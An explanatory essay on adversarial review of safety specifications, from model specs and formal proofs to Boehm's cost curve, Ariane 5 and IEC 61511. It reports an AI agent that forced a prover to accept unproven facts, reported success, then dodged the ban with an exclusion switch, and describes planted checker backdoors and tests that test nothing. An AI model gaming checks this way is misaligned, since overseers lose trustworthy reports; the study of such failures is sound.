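# Adversarial review of safety specifications: when to review, who should review, and how many passes

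## What is a safety-relevant specification, and what does adversarial review look for?

A specification is a document that states what a system must and must not do, and under what conditions. Engineers write specifications for railway signals, infusion pumps and encryption software, and AI companies now write them for the behaviour of their models. A specification is safety-relevant if errors in it could lead to harm even when the system follows it exactly. Adversarial review, or red-team review, is review by people whose task is to show that the specification fails. These reviewers look for defects, which include omissions, contradictions, ambiguities, loopholes and wrong aims.

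The best-known documents of this sort in AI are model specs, which are developers' written descriptions of how their AI models should behave. Some developers call theirs a constitution. Developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case is meant to provide assurance, which is justified confidence that a claim about safety is true. Evidence that a system obeys its rules gives that confidence only if the rules are good, so critics of a safety case end up reading specifications too.

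### Following the document and having the right document

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. Validation, as used here, checks whether the specification is the right one. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm described the difference as building the product right versus building the right product. *AI for software engineering* (2025) treats a specification as a precise description of "what you want" that verification tools can check a program against. Those tools do not check whether the description itself is right.

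Consider an AI agent that reorders drugs for a hospital ward under three clauses:

1. Never order more of a drug in one day than the daily limit.
2. Never let the stock of a drug run out.
3. Ask a pharmacist before placing an unusual order.

On most days an agent can follow all three clauses. But suppose the daily limit for morphine is 40 vials, the ward has 10 left, and a coach crash means that patients will need 60 by midnight. Clause 1 allows the agent to order at most 40 vials, while clause 2 requires it to order more than 50, because the order plus the 10 in stock must exceed 60. Asking the pharmacist does not help, because nothing in clause 3 lets a pharmacist lift the limit. The agent must therefore breach clause 1 or clause 2, and the writers never chose which.

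The word "unusual" is undefined. It could refer to the size of an order, the drug, the hour, or a departure from the ward's past orders. A programmer who interprets it as "more than 10 vials at once" without consulting anyone creates a loophole. An agent could order 40 vials in a day through eight orders of five, and no pharmacist would be alerted because no single order counts as unusual. This could happen without any intent to evade the rule. A routine that restocks the cupboard five vials at a time whenever the demand forecast rises would place the same eight orders. If the forecast contained a typing error, the ward would accumulate morphine that a pharmacist would have questioned, while the order log showed full compliance.

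Other defects are less obvious. The specification doesn't cover what the agent should do when no pharmacist answers. Clause 2 also arguably has the wrong aim, because the hospital wants patients to get the right drug in time, but a shelf of expired vials would satisfy the clause.

To define the kinds of defect precisely, let P(s) be the set of actions that the specification permits in situation s, and let A(s) be the set of actions that are actually acceptable. A contradiction is a situation where P(s) is empty. A loophole is an action in P(s) but not in A(s). An ambiguity exists where two competent readers derive different versions of P(s) from the same words. An omission usually leaves P(s) too wide because nobody thought of s, and a wrong aim makes P(s) differ from A(s) wherever the aim matters. Verification compares the system's actions with P, while validation compares P with A, which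 nobody has written down.

### Why a proof does not settle the matter

Formal verification is the strictest way to compare a system with P, but it can still miss errors in P itself. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step. A proof that passes establishes the statement exactly as its authors typed it, including any errors in it.

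The most famous recent proof nearly had this problem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with the AI model Claude, as seventeen million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that an early formal version depended on the value Lean assigns to the function at s = 1, where it has no value in ordinary mathematics. Nobody had chosen that value, and if it had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. Loeffler and Stoll, whose project *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) includes a formal statement of the hypothesis, showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes s = 1. Mathematicians had repaired the statement before anyone proved it, which is partly why they could certify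 the result within a day. Fukui adds that a statement deserves more scrutiny when the author of its proof chose it.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write encryption and networking code together with machine-checked proofs about it. The prover accepted all 49,280 proof obligations, but at least two modules still had faults. One encoding routine always used two bits per coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Tests against published examples caught this. In the module for SSH, the remote-login protocol, the agent had swapped two fields in the formula for deriving keys. This fault was caught in a trial with a standard, independent SSH program, when the opening handshake worked but the first encrypted packet failed. The proofs for both modules covered only the absence of run-time errors such as overflow, so the specifications omitted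 the properties that failed.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that no tool can, even in principle, check whether a formal statement S captures an informal question Q. The check would need a formal version of Q, S′, and whether S′ captures Q is the original problem again. The regress stops only when a person judges that some formal object means what people intended. One of their examples comes from Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres. The proved theorem bounds the density inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, but two quantifiers are in the wrong order, so the constant c can vary from one packing to the next. The intended theorem needs a single c for all packings. A hospital makes the same mistake if it writes "every ward has a daily limit" when it means that one limit applies to every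 ward.

Their argument covers whether the text matches the intention, but not defects within the text, some of which a machine can find once the text is formal. *Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build formally verified software, records 38 cases with machine-checked evidence that a specification was false of the reference program, was impossible to satisfy, or contradicted a neighbouring specification. The same kind of check would find the clash between the limit and the empty cupboard, but not the wrong aim behind clause 2. Errors that such checks miss matter in practice, since *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), drawing on older work in software verification, ranks specification errors as dangerous as programming bugs.

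### A flaw that only a reader can stop

A red-team exercise from November 2026 shows where the boundary lies. Many security analyses ask a program called a solver whether any attack on a system exists. The answer "unsatisfiable" means that none does, but it leaves nothing to inspect. The solver can supply a certificate with its answer, which a small checker can then examine. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes such checkers, for which AI agents wrote all the code and proofs. A human reviewed the specifications, and the project then froze them so that the agents could not quietly weaken them, though freezing does not correct errors already in the specifications.

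The project then attacked its own safeguards with 61 planted defects in six classes, and considered a further class on paper.

| Attack | Planted | Got through at first | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 | Verified checker |
| Edit of a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | File protection |
| Hidden bypass of the verifier | 4 | 2 | Scan of the code |
| Test that tests nothing | 7 | 7 | Scan of the tests |
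| Altered verdict message | 3 | 3 | Freeze on the output code |
| Faulty translation into solver queries | 39 | 0 | Translation validator |
| Flaw that the specification permits | Not built | – | Specification review only |

Fourteen of the 61 got through. None did after repairs, but the rerun used the same catalogue that had guided the repairs, so it is weak evidence about whether the next variant would get through.

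The last row matters most here. The frozen specification for one checker guaranteed only that whenever the checker accepts a certificate, the solver's answer is right. A checker could satisfy that guarantee and pass every mechanical safeguard while rejecting valid certificates on a hidden trigger or copying its confidential input to an outside channel. (A ward agent bound only by clause 1 could likewise comply by never ordering anything.) Philipp did not build these backdoors, but inferred that they were possible from the theorem and from what each safeguard checks. This is a sound way to establish that a text permits something, but it does not show how often an agent would exploit it. The remedy is for a reviewer to notice the gap and demand a stronger specification, for instance one that requires a proof that the checker accepts all valid certificates.

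### How an adversarial review proceeds

The organiser first sets the scope of the review by fixing the version of the text under attack, the system and setting it will govern, the harms that count, and the background documents that reviewers may read. For the ward agent, someone has to decide whether reviewers may question the daily limit itself or only the wording around it. Ruling out questions about aims will make the report cleaner but less useful. Scope also determines what expertise the team needs, and even a short text can require a lot. Kallel and El Louadi examined ten mathematical results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026 and found 379 times as much proof as statement. Yet the statements relied on 218 custom definitions that a specialist would have to compare with the standard ones.

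Reviewers then attack the specification, looking more for situations where it fails than for bad sentences. They might find a day on which no order satisfies every clause, an order that satisfies every clause and still hurts someone, or a word that two pharmacists apply differently. The best finding is a concrete case that other people can rerun. In the project on solver checkers, AI agents working in separate sessions reviewed the formal account of one translation step six times. Four of the six reviews failed it, while the project's own validator reported full success every time. One reviewer constructed an input that made the whole chain certify a false claim, and the project kept that input as a permanent test.

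Reviewers report each finding with the case, the clauses involved and the harm that would follow. They should also list the attacks that failed, since a reader cannot otherwise tell a sound clause from one that nobody attacked. Reviewers may suggest new wording, but they then have a stake in it.

A repair is a change the authors make in response to a finding. The ward's authors might give an on-call pharmacist the power to lift the limit, and define "unusual" by the day's total instead of the single order. Repairs can easily go wrong. *Vero* reports that the first draft of one repair was unsound because it still failed for very large inputs. In Philipp's first project, an agent that could not complete some proofs inserted a command that makes the prover accept a fact without proof, and reported success. After a new rule forbade this, the agent used a switch that excludes code from proof altogether.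 That switch could not be banned outright because some code legitimately needs it.

A finding is closed when someone other than the author of the repair reruns the case and confirms that it no longer works, or when a named person accepts the remaining risk in writing. A repair to one clause can also undo conclusions about others. In *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians reviewed formal statements separately from the proofs, first as written and then as Lean expanded them to fill in the implicit parts. When they had to correct a shared statement, the coordinator recorded the change and reopened every review it affected.

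A pass is one complete review of one version of a specification by one team. Its detection rate is the share of the defects in that version that it finds. Software engineers call a second pass, made after repairs, a re-inspection.

Adversarial review differs from three similar activities. Colleagues who comment on a draft usually want to help it along, and they fill its gaps with what they know the author meant, which an adversarial reviewer deliberately avoids doing. A compliance auditor takes the clauses as given and compares the ward's order log with them, so eight orders of five vials would pass. "Red teaming" in AI usually means attacking a finished model to make it misbehave, perhaps by sending the ward agent a forged note from a pharmacist. The forgery may work because of a fault in the agent's training rather than in the text, and clauses 1 and 2 would still contradict each other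 even if it failed.

### Disagreement between models as a clue

Finished models can still help reviewers decide where to look in a specification. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write user requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. This produced over 300,000 varied scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and an AI classifier scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposed to the value) to 6 (strongly in favour). A scenario's disagreement score is the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the two values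 divides them more. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

To relate disagreement among models to a written specification, the researchers checked five OpenAI models against the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Three AI judges read the document and decided by majority whether each answer complied. All five models failed together in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where they disagreed strongly, a ratio of 4.6. The rate rose from 0.7% in the lowest band of disagreement to 9.7% in the highest, a factor of more than 13. The paper's headline figure of 5 to 13 times more violations therefore counts scenarios in which every model failed, and it treats answers the judges found ambiguous as failures.

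It makes sense to count joint failures because if a text is clear and five models try noticeably different answers, at least one should comply. When none does, there is reason to suspect the text. In one such scenario, the principle "assume best intentions" conflicted with restrictions on risky information that might also serve legitimate research, so helping and refusing each violated one of them. This is the same kind of contradiction as the ward's first. An AI reviewer reading the Model Spec directly has also found contradictions in it.

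The measurement is less reliable than the ratios suggest, though. The judges' agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of 5,000 answers and OpenAI's o3 to 35.5%. If one judge's objection is enough to count as failure, the rate of joint failure in the high-disagreement scenarios rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the judges' disputes to different readings of the principles. That is some evidence of ambiguity, but the true number of defects remains very uncertain.

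Disagreement between models is a reason to reread a clause, but it does not by itself show that the clause is at fault. Models differ in training as well as in how they resolve an unclear text, and they can differ while all of them comply. When asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models declined to explain home-made firearms, but only some suggested safer options. The judges passed every answer because the text gave no basis for ranking them. Agreement does not show that a text is sound, either. Five ward agents that all split their orders into fives would show no disagreement. Similarly, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the researchers read as a breach of the document's principle of presenting any point on the spectrum of opinion.

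### The three rules

That leaves review by people who read the document and try to find flaws in it. They should review the specification both early, as a draft on which no design, training or testing yet depends, and late, when the text is nearly final and the system and its setting are known. The review team should exclude the authors and anyone else with a stake in approval, so that the reviewers are independent of the authors' work (technical independence), chain of command (managerial) and budget (financial). The team should make at least two passes, because one pass will miss some defects and the repairs can add new ones.

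## Why review a specification before anything is built on it?

The usual argument for early review is that a defect costs more to repair the longer it remains. The evidence for this is weaker than expected for such a well-known claim, but there are other reasons to review a draft.

### How a loophole spreads

The loophole on the hospital ward began with the word "unusual", which a programmer read as "more than 10 vials at once". Other people then built on that reading. The order screen highlighted orders above 10 vials, the training sheet told pharmacists to expect an alert above 10, and the database stored each order separately because nothing needed a daily total. Each of these people copied the original mistake without making a new one. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) quotes Steve McConnell, a writer on software practice, who observed that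 changing one sentence of a requirements document can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of user documentation.

By now the hospital has also made plans based on the specification. Suppose the 10-vial check produces three alerts a night, which one on-call pharmacist can handle. Counting the day's total instead would close the loophole but produce thirty alerts. Making that change in the draft takes one line of text, but a month before launch it requires a new database field, a rewritten screen, a second pharmacist on the night rota and probably a delay. That gives whoever promised the launch date a reason to believe the loophole is unlikely to matter.

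Testing may not reveal the problem, because the testers work from the same text. A tester who reads the 10-vial rule will check that an order of 12 triggers an alert and an order of 5 does not. Eight orders of 5 would then each pass. In the earlier notation, a loophole lies in P(s) but outside A(s), and a test derived from the specification accepts anything in P(s). Such tests miss a wrong aim in the same way. They can expose a contradiction, but only if a tester thinks of a case like the coach crash, tries to write down the correct result and discovers that there isn't one.

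A simple formula separates the parts of this argument. Let E be the cost of repairing a defect in the draft, and L the cost of repairing it late. Let ρ be the probability that the organisation makes the repair when the finding arrives late, and H the expected harm if it does not, in the same units as the costs. If early findings always lead to repairs, the gain from finding a defect early rather than late is

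ρL + (1 − ρ)H − E.

Suppose an early repair takes one hour. If a late repair takes 100 hours and always happens, catching the flaw early saves 99 hours. If a late repair also takes one hour, but the organisation shelves one late finding in ten and each shelved finding does harm equivalent to 1,000 hours of work, catching the flaw early saves the equivalent of 99.9 hours on average. A modest reluctance to reopen old decisions can therefore matter as much as a hundredfold increase in repair time. Most of the published evidence, however, is about how much work late repairs take.

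### Boehm's curve and the data behind it

Barry Boehm first reported in 1976 that repair costs rise steeply from one phase of a project to the next. The famous chart of this increase comes from Boehm's 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*. In one widely copied version, a requirements defect costs 40 times as much to repair at acceptance testing as it does during requirements work. In another, the cost for large projects rises a hundredfold before the software reaches the customer.

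Menzies and colleagues looked for the data behind the curve and found that nearly every citation led back to that book or to Boehm's related papers. The curve combines figures from large systems of the 1970s at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. Nobody published the individual data points, and for two of the four sources it is unclear whether "cost" means working time or money. Later evidence is often even weaker. A 2004 NASA report listed nine sets of cost ratios as the results of earlier studies, but Menzies and colleagues found that only Boehm's rested on real project data. Four were invented examples, and one series (1, 10, 100, 1,000) had no source. Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book on folklore in software engineering, concluded that the evidence for the curve "just isn't up to any reasonable standard", according to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013).

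That doesn't make the curve false. Later reports also describe steep rises. In a series of expert workshops, participants from Toshiba and IBM said that repairs in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much after delivery as early on, though they too gave no raw data. Other reports don't show a steep rise. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to repair early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

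Boehm also qualified the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that repairing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times as expensive as repairing it during requirements and design, and explained that they had added "often" on purpose. They put the ratio nearer to 5 to 1 for small, non-critical systems. Good architecture can lower it even for large critical systems by keeping most repairs inside one small module. The ward's repair would be cheaper if the screen and the alerts both used a single module to decide what counts as unusual.

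### What checkers recovered by starting early

A more direct way to value early review is to measure how much of its cost it recovers. J. W. Radatz did this in 1981 for four large military and aerospace programs, in a study for the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center. Wallace and Fujii (1989) give the fullest later account in *Software Verification and Validation*. The four programs had 90,000 to 176,000 lines of code, took two and a half to four years to build, and included missile tracking and avionics. Between 5 and 12 people from outside the development team checked the work on each program.

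When the checkers began at the requirements phase, finding errors early saved 92 to 180 percent of what the checking cost, compared with 20 to 28 percent when they began at coding. They reported 1,259 discrepancies in all and found 50 to 89 percent of the errors before development testing began. Each error they reported saved programmers 1.3 to 6.1 hours, after subtracting the time spent reading the report.

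These are the best figures in favour of starting early, and they come from four projects. Nobody built the same systems without checkers, so the savings are estimates. The projects that started early may also have differed in other ways from those that started late. Wallace and Fujii's account is inconsistent too. They first say that one project started its checks at coding and another at testing, but then attribute the lower savings to two projects that started at coding. Radatz wrote the study at Logicon, where Fujii worked, so the main account of it does not come from an outsider. Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, repeat the percentages and infer that a project with independent checkers costs about the same as one without. That is reasonable for the projects that started at requirements, but not for those where checking recovered only a fifth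 to a quarter of its cost.

Wallace and Fujii set Radatz's results beside a less happy experience at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. There, independent checkers followed three flight-dynamics projects of 10,000 to 50,000 lines from the requirements onwards. They did find errors earlier, but correcting the errors cost no less than on other projects at the centre, the finished software was no more reliable, and the developers' productivity was the lowest the laboratory had recorded. Page (1981), also reporting from Goddard, lists fewer ambiguous and misread requirements among the benefits, but no fall in the cost of correcting errors. The checking team averaged 1.1 people, compared with at least 5 in Radatz's projects, and the programs were smaller. Both may explain the difference. Still, the Goddard projects show that early discovery and cheaper repair do not always go together. (In an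 experiment at Virginia Tech, the group with independent checkers also detected errors earlier, as *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* reports.)

### Where dangerous errors begin

Cost studies usually treat all defects alike, but a safety reviewer cares most about the few that could hurt someone. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) examined safety-related errors separately. Of the software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, the study classified 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. Lutz traced each one from the fault in the program to the human error behind it, and then to the flaw in the project's methods that had made the human error likely.

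About half of the safety-related faults (52 percent on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo) were cases where the software did something its functional requirements did not call for. Others were missing operations, such as a check that an input is plausible, or wrong values for a condition or limit. Faults in conditions and limits were especially dangerous, with 73 percent of them safety-related. The ward's threshold of 10 vials would belong in this group. The main human cause of each of these kinds of fault was developers' failure to recognise or understand a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind, the requirement was missing from the documents. Faults in the interfaces between components instead came mostly from poor communication between the software developers and other teams.

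Lutz concluded that safety-related errors tend to originate earlier in development than other errors, in inadequate requirements rather than in design, and recommended identifying hazards early in requirements analysis. This is good evidence that reviewers should look for safety errors in the requirements, but weaker evidence that they would have found them, since a reviewer at the time might also have missed a requirement that the engineers didn't think of. Some requirements also can't be identified that early. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, a later paper on spacecraft and similar systems, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) observe that engineers continue to discover requirements after deployment.

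### The 171 projects without a curve

The most serious challenge to the cost argument comes from Menzies and colleagues, who tested for what they call the delayed issue effect in 171 software projects run between 2006 and 2014. Developers logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phases in which each defect was introduced and removed. The researchers calculated the time per defect by dividing the time spent on a task, such as an inspection or a test, by the number of defects removed in that task. The figure therefore includes the time spent noticing the problem, preparing a repair and checking it.

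The table below shows how long it took to repair defects that entered during requirements work. Nine out of ten repairs took no longer than the figure in the last column.

| Where the team removed the defect | Median minutes | 90th percentile, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements, private review | 13 | 42 |
| Requirements, group inspection | 12 | 40 |
| Design, private review | 10 | 34 |
| Design, group inspection | 9 | 38 |
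| Code, group inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

The table shows nothing close to a fortyfold rise. Menzies and colleagues count the effect only if repair in a later phase takes longer than in all the earlier phases combined. The 33 minutes at integration test are well below the 67-minute total for the earlier phases. None of the differences in the table passed their statistical tests. Across all kinds of defect, only one difference did, a threefold rise for defects that were introduced during planning and remained until unit test.

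Wilson (2021) had taught Boehm's curve for more than twenty years but accepted, in a review of this result also titled *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, that it was wrong. Data from another project also count against the curve. Shape of Code's *increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) fits 7,000 defects to a curve in which repair time grows roughly with the square root of the number of phases between mistake and discovery. A defect found four phases later would then take about twice as long to repair as one found a phase later.

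But finding no significant difference does not show that there was no difference. Requirements defects that survived until integration or system test took roughly two to three times as long to repair as those caught in the first review, both at the median and at the 90th percentile. Repair times varied enormously, and the researchers reported a pair of phases with as few as 30 defects, so a real doubling or tripling could easily fail to reach significance under a strict test. For these projects, the data rule out a steep version of Boehm's curve but not a gentle one.

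Half of the projects in the study had six people or fewer and lasted 61 days or less, and the median size among those that counted their code was about 4,200 lines. Banking systems, consumer applications and engineering tools were common, though the sample included 19 aviation projects and 15 for medical devices. Every project used the Team Software Process, a method from the institute that employed two of the paper's four authors. At several stages from requirements onwards, developers check their own work against a list of their past errors, and colleagues then inspect it. Teams removed 44 percent of all defects before coding began. The study therefore compares early and late repairs within projects that already reviewed early, so it does not show what would have happened if projects had skipped early review. Menzies and colleagues suggest that modern methods may have reduced the effect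 by removing risk sooner.

The result applies only partly to safety specifications. The researchers did not separate severe defects from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the repairs were simple changes to documentation. They measured nothing after delivery, which is when a safety defect does its harm. The subgroups of projects, including aviation and medical, were too small to analyse separately. Menzies and colleagues say that the effect may persist in high-assurance software or complex architectures, but that they have no evidence either way.

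For a small, modular system like the ward agent, it seems reasonable to assume that a late repair takes two or three times as long as an early one. Nobody has a trustworthy number for large systems, but Radatz's projects, which were far larger and ran for years, suggest that the ratio could be much higher. We can't estimate ρ, the chance that a late finding leads to a repair at all, from this evidence, because the logs that Menzies and colleagues used included only repaired defects.

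### What happens to critics who arrive late

Evidence on ρ comes from interviews with 17 people in China who attack generative AI systems for a living, study such attacks or manage related work (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025, *Organization Matters*). Eleven described red teaming that began after the software had been built, and four said it started just before release. At that point, findings about wording filters or single outputs were manageable, but findings about the architecture threatened the schedule, and managers resisted them.

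One participant tested a weather-prediction system. The red team got in through a backdoor and paused the sensors that fed the AI, and the defending team couldn't repair the flaw because it lay in the architecture. Managers at first thought the red team's fabricated disaster reports might make good promotional material, but they later ordered the attacks to stop. Another participant recalled that on the fifth day of testing the boss hinted that the defenders should win to avoid trouble later. Ren and colleagues attribute the resistance partly to sunk costs and partly to decisions developers had made long before the red team arrived, such as fixing the model architecture or defining the use case narrowly. They recommend involving red teamers from the start, when the system is still changing and its developers are more open to criticism.

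The sample is small, and more than half of the participants had under a year's experience of red teaming. They attacked products rather than specifications, and Ren and colleagues had no comparison group of critics who arrived early. The interviews therefore show that organisations sometimes shelve serious late findings, but not how often, or how much better early critics fare. Even so, the mechanism applies at least as strongly to specifications. If a reviewer finds that clause 2 of the ward's document has the wrong aim, everything the hospital has built to serve that clause is in doubt, and a manager with a launch date would rather not hear that.

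### Drafts that keep changing

A practical objection is that drafts change too fast to be worth attacking. A finding about clause 14 is useless if the authors then delete the clause. Boehm and Basili partly support this objection. They point out that the requirements for interactive systems often emerge from building prototypes and watching people use them, and they warn against treating every later change to a system's definition as an avoidable defect. One researcher interviewed by Ren and colleagues praised constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, because developers can quickly change the text when laws or values change. If the text of an AI specification is that easy to edit, its authors could apparently wait until the end for criticism.

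A specification is easy to edit, but repairing a flaw late can take more work than repairing it early. By then developers may have trained a model on the old wording and scored its answers against it, and editing the sentence undoes neither. Whether early review wastes effort depends on what the critics examine. Reviewing the wording of a first draft line by line probably is a waste, but the aims, the list of hazards and the ranking of clauses usually change more slowly. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that testing only what already exists misses the original purpose of red teaming, which was to challenge a plan before anyone approved it. At the outset, they would have critics ask whether the problem needs AI at all, who might misuse the system, and what it must never do. During design, they would have critics ask how people might game the system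 or come to rely on it too much. They support this with argument rather than an experiment, but the questions take little time to ask. On the ward, asking how people might game the system leads fairly directly to split orders.

Findings can also stay useful after the draft changes if reviewers write them as cases. "Ten vials in stock, sixty needed by midnight, a limit of forty" remains a good test of the next draft even if its clauses are renamed. The sensible time for an early pass is therefore after the main decisions are written down and shortly before anyone starts substantial work based on them. For the ward, that is before the programmer begins work, and for a model spec, it is before anyone produces training data from the text.

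### Critics who grow attached

Critics who join early may also come to like the design. They hear the reasons for each choice, see the authors accept their suggestions, and after some months read the text much as the authors do. Ren and colleagues found something similar among in-house red teamers. One participant said that people who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines, which makes them less inventive and easier for the defenders to anticipate.

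In that example the trouble came from working closely with the developers, and a critic who arrives late but works as closely with them would have the same problem. An organiser can give early critics the draft and the background documents, take their findings in writing, and leave the repairs to the authors. That keeps the critics from defending wording they wrote themselves, but they will understand less about why the authors made their choices, and may report a few problems that a short conversation would have cleared up. They will still grow used to the text after reading several drafts, so the organiser should then add readers who have seen none of those drafts, and should not take the original critics' growing comfort with the text as a sign that it has improved.

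## Why review it again when it is nearly final?

An early pass covers only the draft that exists at the time. By launch, the authors will have added clauses, engineers will have built a particular system, and its users may not be the people the authors had in mind.

Suppose the ward's early reviewers did their job well. Nine months later, after a shortage, the purchasing department adds a fourth clause: "If the supplier runs out of a drug, order the nearest equivalent." Clause 1 limits each drug separately, so an agent that has already ordered 40 vials of morphine may order 40 of hydromorphone, which is several times as strong. Neither clause is faulty on its own, and nobody could have found the problem before both existed.

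No reader of the draft could have known that the finished agent would resend an order whenever the supplier's website failed to confirm it, and the text leaves open whether the daily limit counts vials ordered or delivered. The hospital has also decided to install the agent on the children's ward, where a limit of 40 adult vials is far too high, and has replaced its night pharmacist with a telephone line that three hospitals share. Clause 3 still requires the agent to ask a pharmacist, but it was written for one who would answer within minutes.

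In the earlier notation, P(s) can stay the same while A(s) changes or new situations arise, so a sound clause can become a loophole without anyone editing it.

### A requirement inherited from Ariane 4

This happened to the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry, traced the loss to errors in specification and design.

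Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, to measure the rocket's orientation and movement. Both ran the same software, taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Before launch, each unit has to align itself by working out which way is down and which is north. On Ariane 4 this took 45 minutes or more, so having to repeat it after a halt in the last seconds of the countdown could have meant missing a short launch window. The engineers therefore required the alignment routine to keep running for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode, which gave the ground equipment time to take back control. The requirement was more than ten years old, and the feature had been used once, in 1989.

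Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation sequence and did not need the feature. The project kept it so that the two rockets would share software. The routine therefore ran for about 40 seconds of flight, when its results were meaningless.

The flight path had also changed, with Ariane 5 building up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a number related to that velocity exceeded 32,767, the largest value its 16-bit format could hold. The supplier of the units had followed its specification, which required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. That rule made sense for random hardware faults, because the other unit would still be working. But this fault was in the shared software, and the standby unit had shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output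 as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

Engineers had looked for errors of this kind and found seven variables at risk. They protected four, because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed each had a physical limit or a large safety margin. The source code did not record that reasoning, so outside reviewers had little chance to question it. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, and nobody tested the units on that trajectory.

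All the major partners and some outside experts took part in the project's reviews. They did not fully analyse the software's limits, notice that the tests could not expose them, or realise what might happen if alignment continued in flight. Lions calls the review process "a contributory factor in the failure".

To catch the flaw, late reviewers of the specification would have had to ask what the alignment requirement was for and whether that purpose still applied to Ariane 5. They would also have had to ask how fast Ariane 5 would be moving sideways 40 seconds after lift-off, whether the software could represent the resulting value, and what would happen under the shutdown rule if both units met the same error at once. The inquiry similarly recommended that reviewers identify every implicit assumption about the values the software will meet, and examine the substance of arguments instead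 of checking that someone has carried out a verification.

The Ariane 5 case shows only that a requirement's approval does not carry over when engineers reuse it in a new setting. It doesn't show that late review is enough, because Ariane 5 had late reviews and still failed. Anyone with the predicted trajectory could also have asked these questions years earlier. The inquiry knew where to look, while the reviewers had been handling thousands of potential problems, and Lions concedes that errors of this type are hard to spot.

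### How IEC 61511 spaces its reviews

Some safety standards tie reviews to the stages of a project. IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers the automatic systems that shut down a chemical plant or refinery when sensors detect danger. Each has a safety requirements specification. The standard calls for a functional safety assessment, in which a team judges from evidence whether the system achieves the safety it should. In the first edition, IEC (2003) suggests five stages for this:

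1. after the hazard analysis, once the safety requirements specification exists;
2. after the design;
3. after installation and final testing, once operating and maintenance procedures exist;
4. after some experience of running the system;
5. after a modification, and before decommissioning.

The assessors compare the system with its specification and also consider whether the requirements themselves are "complete, consistent and sufficient", according to the 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), an industry group's guide.

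Stage 3 is compulsory and must take place before the hazards are present, which in practice means before anyone pumps in the fuel or chemicals. Its purpose under the standard is to make sure that the project has those hazards under proper control. The timing makes sense because this is the last chance to find a flaw before it can hurt anyone, and the first time that assessors can compare the specification with the installed equipment, the written procedures and a trained staff. The consultancy page exida's *Which FSAs do I have to perform* points out that if the project skipped the first two stages, the stage 3 team must also do the work of those stages.

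The second edition, from 2016, made periodic assessments at stage 4 compulsory too, according to *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016). Part of their purpose is to check that people are running and maintaining the plant as its designers assumed they would. IEC (2026) still sells this edition, with a 2017 amendment.

The standard also explains why some requirements cannot be final at stage 1. Suppose a plant's ordinary controls and its emergency shutdown system use the same model of sensor. One fault in that model could cause an emergency and also disable the protection against it. The people doing the first hazard analysis may be unable to see this because nobody has designed the shutdown system yet. The standard tells them to reconsider the requirements once the design is complete. Ariane 5's identical units were also vulnerable to a shared fault.

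Small changes to a plant can matter too, because they may change how much protection it needs. The 61508 Association's examples include a new controller setting, a denser fluid and more people in the area.

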